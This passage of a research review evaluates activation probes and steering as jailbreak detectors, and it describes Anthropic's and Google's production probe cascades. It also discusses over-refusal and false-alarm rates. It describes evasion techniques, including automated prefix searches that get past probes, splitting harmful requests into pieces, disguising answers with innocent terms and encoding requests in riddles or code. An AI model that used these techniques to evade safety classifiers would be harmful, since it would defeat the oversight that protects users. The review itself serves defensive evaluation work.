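JBShield's small MMLU loss is weak evidence that it is safe for ordinary users. CAST also steers only some prompts, and its MMLU score barely changed, but it refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. AdaSteer's 65% is also far below the 98% that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same model on standard over-refusal tests. Canesse and colleagues retuned the method for their experiment, which may explain part of the difference, but their harmless prompts were also much closer to the harmful ones.

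Steering can make a model's answers worse even when the model refuses few harmless prompts. With AdaSteer, Mistral-7B refused only 4% of the similar harmless prompts but lost almost 12 points on MMLU.

Steering can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering for each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so steering along the toxicity direction could change a model's politeness even if the toxicity and politeness directions are nearly perpendicular. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for other purposes partly overlap the refusal direction and change how often attacks succeed. A company that steers its model for tone should repeat its jailbreak tests afterwards.

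*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, evaluating 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. It tested steering towards topics and styles instead of refusal, so its results apply to JBShield only indirectly. Stronger steering generally had more side effects. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall.

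Side effects also tended to worsen on unfamiliar prompts. Yang and colleagues prepared the methods in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference of means on the smaller model, the intended effect stayed at 0.31 on a two-point scale, but the loss in relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. A harmless question in Zulu that JBShield wrongly flags could also get a less relevant answer, even if the model doesn't refuse it.

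## Where probes fail: unfamiliar prompts and adaptive attackers

Researchers have mostly tested probes on prompts from the same collections used to train them. In real use, a detector also faces prompts from other sources, including some written to evade it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues took probes with near-perfect scores and tested them on prompts from a different collection, changing nothing else. The probes missed almost every harmful prompt.

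### From 99% to zero

One study trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one collection of harmless prompts with one collection of harmful prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

The harder test used three collections that were absent from the probes' training data. Each probe was trained on Alpaca and one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives accuracy for some of the combinations.

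| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar prompts | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
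| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy there is the share of prompts it flags, and a score of 0% means it flagged none. A probe that called every prompt harmless would score 0% on HarmBench, 100% on Dolly and 50% on an equal mixture of the two. The Gemma probe did slightly worse than that. At its threshold, it flagged about 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. The Llama probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 14% of Dolly's prompts and 42% of AdvBench's harmful ones, which is a weak signal in the right direction.

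The choice of harmful training collection greatly affected how well probes detected new harmful prompts. In each of the seven models, probes trained with BeaverTailsEval caught more of both new harmful collections than probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions. The choice of layer mattered less. Across three models, probes caught 32% to 46% of AdvBench using a middle layer and 34% to 43% using the last layer. Even at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, probes separated the familiar collections with 94% to 98% accuracy. The collections must therefore differ in ways that can be detected with very little understanding of the prompts.

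### Words, phrasing and alarming vocabulary

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns, and they ran three studies to find out which. In the first, they replaced the probe with naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. Its accuracy on familiar collections ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to do well on these benchmarks, though the probes may have reached their scores using different evidence.

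The second study ran a more direct test. It used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. On one model, Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network made the same mistake about as often.

In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites so that their phrasing changed too. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical form of the requests in the harmful collections. Phrasing clearly matters a lot, but the test lacks a control because all the paraphrased prompts were harmless. A probe that labels every unfamiliar prompt harmless would score 100%, and the HarmBench results suggest that these probes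 tend to do that. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes can still detect harm.

The third study also found that the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test suite built around alarming words.

The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly, and nearly all Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. That is plausible, but the comparison left out the hard cases, the rewritten prompts and XSTest. Asking also changes the computation, because the model must work out a verdict to answer. Without the question, the last token's hidden state may not contain that verdict.

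### Shortcut learning

A classifier has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't the property its users want to detect. Kale and Vishwanath point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) that held-out prompts from the same collections can't expose a shortcut, because the feature predicts the label in those prompts too.

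Wang and colleagues' training sets made it easy for a probe to learn shortcuts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that treated questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do well in training but miss AdvBench, which also consists of instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged only 5% to 11% of it. But the two training sets differ in many other ways, and a probe can use all of these differences at once.

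A small example shows how a shortcut can hide a perfectly good harm signal. Suppose the first number in a hidden state measures harm and the second measures the form of the prompt. In training, harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones $(2, 2)$. The harm signal is noisy, with a variance of 4 within each class, while the form signal is clean, with a variance of 0.25. Linear discriminant analysis then gives

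$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu = (2/4,\ 2/0.25) = (0.5,\ 8)$$

so form counts 16 times as much as harm. The halfway threshold is 8.5. A harmful prompt in the harmless form, at $(2, 0)$, scores 1, and the probe misses it. A harmless prompt in the harmful form, at $(0, 2)$, scores 16, and the probe flags it. These are the errors that Wang and colleagues found, although the first number measures harm just as well in the new prompts as in the old ones.

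Now suppose that each class is split evenly between the two forms. The average difference between the classes becomes $(2, 0)$, so the probe gives form no weight. If the noise is normally distributed, this probe's AUROC is 0.76 using the harm signal alone. The first probe reached 0.998 on its own training collections because it could also use form.

A probe's accuracy can collapse on new prompt collections for two possible reasons. The training data may have let the probe learn an easier feature than harm, which better data can fix. Or the hidden states may contain little information about harm beyond the prompt's wording, in which case better training data won't help.

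### Is the fault in the data or in the hidden states?

The usual fix is to use matched pairs instead of random ones. For example, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) derives its directions from the 100 topic-matched pairs in JailbreakBench.

Kale and Vishwanath ran the cleanest test of how training data affects a probe, though for prompt injections instead of harmful requests. In the usual set-up, seven numbers describing text length and position in the conversation were enough to detect injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without access to the model. They added two kinds of harmless examples to the probe's training data without changing the classifier: the same moments in conversations without the injection, and harmless notices in the injection's formatting. Across six models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and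 from 92–98% to 3–16% on the look-alike notices. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model.

In applications that were absent from training, the improved probe still raised few false alarms, but it flagged only 58% of injections that had no special formatting. The standard probe flagged 95% of these injections but also 94% of the harmless look-alikes, so it barely distinguished the two.

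For harmful requests, *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It built probes in five models from the difference of means between 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. AUROC was at least 0.996 on new prompts of a similar kind, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic, such as adapting a malicious program for use and analysing it during an authorised investigation. With the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

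The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. That doesn't help a detector much, because it has to use one threshold for all prompts. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 in one pair and 6 and 4 in another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scores 7.

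Schwarz's probes raised false alarms on at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the probes Wang and colleagues tested raised them on 40% to 80%. Even a low false alarm rate on XSTest is little evidence that a probe won't flag legitimate work on dangerous topics.

Training on the matched pairs themselves raised AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models Schwarz tested. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. These scores don't prove that the earlier training data were at fault, because a word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and the hidden states gave no measurable advantage over the text. Language models wrote the pairs, and the legitimate requests may share words that give them away, so matched pairs can introduce new shortcuts even when they remove the anticipated ones.

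A broader collection also helped. Schwarz used about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and corrected for variation within the categories, much as discriminant analysis does. This method reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any of the 70 pairs. This method and a related one, with thresholds set from the same collection, caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. Blocking 13% to 26% is a big improvement on 69% to 99%, but it still stops many legitimate requests.

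*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) offers better evidence that hidden states contain more than vocabulary. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose harmless prompts share alarming words with its harmful ones, such as "killing" a Python process and "killing" a person. He tested each probe on a group of prompts left out of its training data. In four base models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, however, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, a difference of only 0.03 in the weakest case.

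Training on more varied data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and tested each probe on a dataset excluded from its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 on the excluded datasets. Fomin's probes caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught at most 42% and 29%. The set-ups differ in other ways, but this improvement is what we would expect if narrow training data caused much of the collapse.

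Missing more than half of HarmBench is still a poor result, and none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried fixed it. A classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made the harm probe slightly worse on average, so some of those directions probably also carry information about harm.

Such a probe might still be worth having for catching jailbreaks. In Fomin's comparison with Llama Guard, where both raised false alarms on 3% to 4% of benign prompts, the probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 29%. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 65%.

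Another approach builds on the finding that models recognise harm when asked. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the message, and used the hidden state at the end of that instruction as the probe's input. On unfamiliar datasets, this raised AUROC by an average of about 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.03 for Gemma-4-12B and less than 0.01 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Llama on HarmBench, it rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't seem to come from the model answering the question about harm. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

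On this evidence, Wang and colleagues were right about the probes they tested but went too far in calling superficial learning inherent to probing, since their training data account for much of the failure. But even with better data, probes make many more mistakes on unfamiliar prompts than on the usual benchmarks.

### Threshold drift

A probe that ranks prompts reasonably well can still fail on unfamiliar ones because its threshold doesn't suit them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set their probes' thresholds to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. At the same threshold, a middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which share their topics with harmful ones, and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench.

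A moderate shift in scores can cause many false positives. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If another harmless collection scores 1.7 higher on average, the same threshold flags 26%. AUROC may not reveal the problem, because it stays the same if harmful scores rise by the same amount.

A threshold set on one dataset can also miss many more harmful prompts on another. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, and it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Replacing the model can make a threshold unreliable too. When he applied his probes unchanged to reasoning models derived from the same base models, AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. But at the default threshold, the false alarm rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

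Recalibrating on real traffic can lead to a strict threshold that misses most attacks, the same problem that Tehabsim and colleagues found. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

### Attackers who adapt

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested probes against attackers who try to evade them. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and two small, older models, mainly Vicuna-7B. Their middle-layer probe looked good at first, with an AUROC of 0.93, and blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests.

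An automated search then added other text in front of each request and discarded any version the probe blocked. Over three runs, this produced 300 prompts, and the probe blocked none of them. The attack obtained a harmful answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% when the model had no defence. A lower threshold would hardly have helped, because the added text cut a prompt's score by 66 points on average, and the highest-scoring attack was still 5 points below the threshold.

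Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the probe on 800 prompts from eight searches, seven of which were not designed to evade it, and it blocked 30. Ordinary jailbreak wording was enough to get past a probe trained on plain requests, so the attacker barely needed to adapt. This fits the distortion account, in which a disguise weakens the harm signal in the hidden states. But a probe that relied on the short, blunt form of plain requests could fail in the same way, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

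The result is far worse than those from Zhang and colleagues' adaptive tests of JBShield, which used weaker attacks. It comes from simple probes on two old models, so it can't replace red-teaming, in which testers try to break the probes a company has deployed.

The early-layer probe was a poor detector of harm. It was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart (AUROC 0.87) than at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64). It blocked 21 of the 100 plain requests and none of the attacks. The middle-layer probe also separated the two harmless collections, with an AUROC of 0.79, so it too responded to more than harm.

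On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, a retrained middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but most of those attacks would have failed without it. The 48 were the requests for which the search found no version that passed the probe. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model without any defence, only one of those 48 requests got a harmful answer.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when they ran the probe on 800 prompts from all the searches against Llama-2. It blocked 514 of them (64%), but almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe as without it (correlation 0.965). A much simpler filter, which looks for unusual tokens, blocked only 295 prompts but stopped far more of the attacks that would have worked. A block rate is weak evidence of protection unless researchers also run the same prompts with the defence switched off.

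### Stacking safeguards

If each safeguard has gaps, an obvious answer is to use several. Suppose two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attack prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the share that gets through both, which amounts to

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 20% and their failures are independent, only 4% of attacks pass both. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12%.

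Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards: the two probes, a guard model, two text filters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the replies. They first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the overlap is probably due to some requests being easier to get answered whatever the defence.

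These correlations shouldn't be used in the formula, because each safeguard was tested on prompts tailored to it. When all seven were tested on the same prompts with Vicuna-7B, four of them, including both probes, blocked few or no prompts and didn't change the model's answers. Adding a safeguard that almost never acts doesn't help, even if its method seems different from the others.

An attacker can also target all the safeguards at once. Without the guard model, the remaining six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and the 47% predicted from the separate tests. The two probes together let through 75%, slightly more than the better probe alone, though the difference could be chance.

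With the guard model included, only 2% of attacks succeeded, but the guard model alone cut the rate to 3%. The guard model made little difference when another language model rewrote the requests. These attacks succeeded 19% of the time against it, although the search tried a median of 24 candidates per request instead of 720. Without any defence, the same kind of attack succeeded 22% of the time.

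The stack rejected far more harmless prompts than the model did without safeguards. Vicuna-7B alone refused 8% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the seven safeguards together to reject 60%, the share that at least one safeguard had blocked or caused the model to refuse when used alone. The full stack rejected 83%, including 23 requests that had passed every safeguard individually. They attribute the extra refusals to the safeguards that change the prompt or the instructions, which together can make the model refuse a request it would answer with either one alone. On OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, the stack rejected 398 of 400.

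## The case for probes in deployed systems: Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google both use probes on live traffic despite these weaknesses. Researchers at each company published an account of this in January 2026, and both groups recommend pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text. The probe's task is then easier than that of most academic detectors, because it mainly has to flag requests for a closer check.

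### Arguments for and against reading activations

The main argument for probes is that they need much less computation than guard models. A guard model has to process the whole conversation, whereas a probe uses hidden states that the protected model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

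Probes can also use meaning that the protected model has already worked out. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an attack that uses a riddle about "winter's breath", which stands for hydrochloric acid. A model that answers correctly has probably represented the acid somewhere in its hidden states, but a small guard model may never solve the riddle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests in cipher. However, Chua and colleagues found that hiding a request in code could suppress the harm signal in the model's hidden states.

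Probes and guard models use different evidence, so they tend to make different mistakes, and a combination can do better than either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The post reports no experiment that isolates this effect, and Alotaibi and Ahmed got all 300 of their attack prompts past a probe on Vicuna-7B. Attacking a commercial model from outside is harder than what they did, because the company can limit how many attempts each user makes.

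However, only someone with access to a model's internals can use a probe. Each new model also needs its own probe, because a direction from one model can mean something different in another. For example, when Anthropic put safeguards like those of Claude Fable 5 on Claude Opus 4.8 for a public test, it kept the same text classifier but trained a new probe on the same data. Probes can also learn shortcuts, and their thresholds may not suit unfamiliar prompts.

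### Why false alarms dominate

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones. In a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones and also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 50,090 flags, or about 0.2%, are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

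$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With a 5% false positive rate, only 0.2% of flagged prompts would be attacks, even if the detector caught every attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise that share to 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless prompts.

How much harm the false alarms do depends on what happens after a flag. Refusing one harmless request in twenty would make a product close to unusable, but sending one in twenty to a guard model is fairly cheap. A cascade takes advantage of this. If the cheap first stage costs $C_1$ per request, the second stage costs $C_2$, and the first stage passes on a share $q$ of traffic, the average cost is

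$$C = C_1 + q\,C_2$$

A cascade can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a guard model catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and a probe placed in front of it forwards 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 94% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, the share of flagged prompts that are malicious rises from 0.9% to 8.6%. If the probe also flags every harmless prompt that the guard model flags, the false positive rate stays at 1% and the cascade only saves money.

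In either case, the guard model never processes an attack that the probe lets through, so an attacker who can reliably lower the probe's score doesn't need to fool the guard model.

### From guard models to probes

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were guard models. The company wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier checked prompts and another checked replies. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

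Later in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a method that needed less compute. They trained probes on a Claude 3 model using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of several sizes from the same model family.

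A probe that averaged the hidden states of the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The researchers attributed this to dilution, meaning that a few harmful tokens raise the average less in a longer prompt. If two neighbouring tokens score 0.9 for harm and all the others score 0.1, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of four tokens but only 0.12 in a prompt of 100.

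They got much better results by keeping the same trained probe and changing how they combined its scores. If $s_t$ is the score for token $t$, an exponential moving average (EMA) is

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

and the prompt's score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the moving average in the example starts near 0.1 and rises to 0.5 and then 0.7 over the two harmful tokens. Adding more harmless text doesn't lower that peak. This version performed better than a classifier costing 2% as much as the main model, but not as well as one costing 9%.

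Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked even better. This classifier used an estimated 4% of the main model's compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. These compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real architecture confidential.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used their detectors as the first stage of a cascade, with the largest classifier as the second. The EMA probe and the retrained layer both cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors. However, their jailbreaks came from people attacking other classifiers, not the probes, and they warn that a cascade could allow new attacks through its weaker first stage.

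### How Anthropic's production probe works

Testers found two ways around Anthropic's original classifiers. They could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions scattered through a program, and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the reply. For its next system, Anthropic therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt.

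These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get a poor answer, though the two scores suggest that some attacks reduce the model's capability much less than others.

The new system's probe also works on the whole exchange, and it scores every token as the model writes its reply. At token $t$, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector $\psi_t$. The probe computes a score from this vector, and during training the researchers average the scores over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

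$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad \bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

A score above zero means an estimated probability of harm above 50%. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the one high score doesn't trigger a flag. If all sixteen score 1, the average is 1. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing one number instead of the last sixteen scores.

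Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange before it is finished. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

The researchers deal with this by giving each token's error a weight that depends on its score:

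$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label, and $\tau$ is 1. Suppose the averaged scores at three points are −4, −2 and 3. The third point gets more than 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.07, compared with 2.06 for a plain average, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little effect on the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with 1.06. This heavy penalty for a confident false alarm makes sense because one flag blocks the rest of the reply.

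In the cascade, the probe first scores every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}$$

If the probe score is 2 and the guard score is −1, the final score is 0.65, so the probe still influences the decision after it has passed an exchange on to the guard.

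### Tests on recorded jailbreaks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first compared detector designs on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data included none of these exchanges. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

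The probe let through fewer successful jailbreaks than a small guard model and nearly matched the larger one built from Haiku 4.5. Its attack success rate was lowest, about 1.4%, when it used every layer, and consistently higher when it used fewer. Removing either the smoothing or the weighted loss made the results worse, and removing both was worst. A window of around 16 tokens worked best. Training on more than a quarter of the available data brought no improvement.

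On harmless scientific requests, however, the probe raised more false alarms than the guard models. WildChat consists of general conversations, so a threshold that works well there can still be too strict for a chemist's questions.

Combining the probe with the Haiku model gave the best results. Their scores on the jailbreaks were less correlated than the two guard models' scores, which supports the claim that probes and text classifiers make different errors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair on the test set, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku model, so this probably made little difference.

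A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the training labels for these experiments, so the probe still depended partly on a guard model. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. All of these results come from recorded attacks, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new probe.

### Cost, refusals and 1,700 hours of attacks

Anthropic paid people to attack four successive systems. The table shows the results of those tests, the computation each system uses relative to the previous generation, and its refusal rate on real traffic.

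| System | Model protected | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

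The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. Newer guard models and more efficient software cut compute by a factor of three, and the first cascade brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4. Replacing that cascade's first stage with a probe cut compute by another factor of eight.

The cost formula reproduces the reduction from this last step. The old first stage was a guard model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used $1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, which lowers the total to 0.055, a 7.9-fold reduction. Anthropic estimates that the finished system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

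Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, by running the system in the background on Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. It compares this with the 0.38% rate of its original 2025 classifiers, a fall of 87%. But a later version of those classifiers had already brought the rate down to 0.073%, and the exchange classifier and the cascade of two guard models both had lower refusal rates than the final system. The probe's clear advantage is that it uses less compute. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct, even at a refusal rate of 0.05%.

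The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get the final system to give detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and could earn up to $35,000. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The attackers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions.

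These results are impressive, but they can't show that the probe made the system more robust. At the oldest system's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. There would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 means very little. Anthropic also changed the reward scheme and four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades.

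Paid testing can also miss attacks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two guard models, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on the definition. An attack that got answers to seven of the eight questions would not count here, but it would under FAR.AI's definition, which requires answers to more than three quarters of the requests.

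Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that software faults sometimes worked as jailbreaks. A classifier gives no protection on traffic that a bug stops it from checking, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

### Google and the problem of long prompts

Google's researchers wanted to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a user can surround a harmful request with entire codebases. Training probes on such long prompts is expensive because their hidden states don't fit in the memory of the training chips. In one experiment, it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probes that would learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

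They took hidden states from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple linear probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens, so that

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. In Google's tests, this probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

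An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. Each of its "heads" computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

where $y_j$ is the hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines its score. This helps, but only up to a point. If each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens have more than 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 2% in the long one. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that its weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it had none there and missed most of the attacks instead.

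The MultiMax design uses only the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. However, in a longer prompt, there are more chances for a harmless token to score highly by accident. If that happened once in a million tokens, a probe would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens but 59% of those with 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred design calculates the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. A harmful passage is therefore averaged only with nearby tokens, and one stray token has less effect than it would on a plain maximum.

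The table shows errors for some of the probes and for two Gemini models that the researchers asked to classify the prompts. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into a story. The last column is an overall error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
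|---|---|---|---|---|---|
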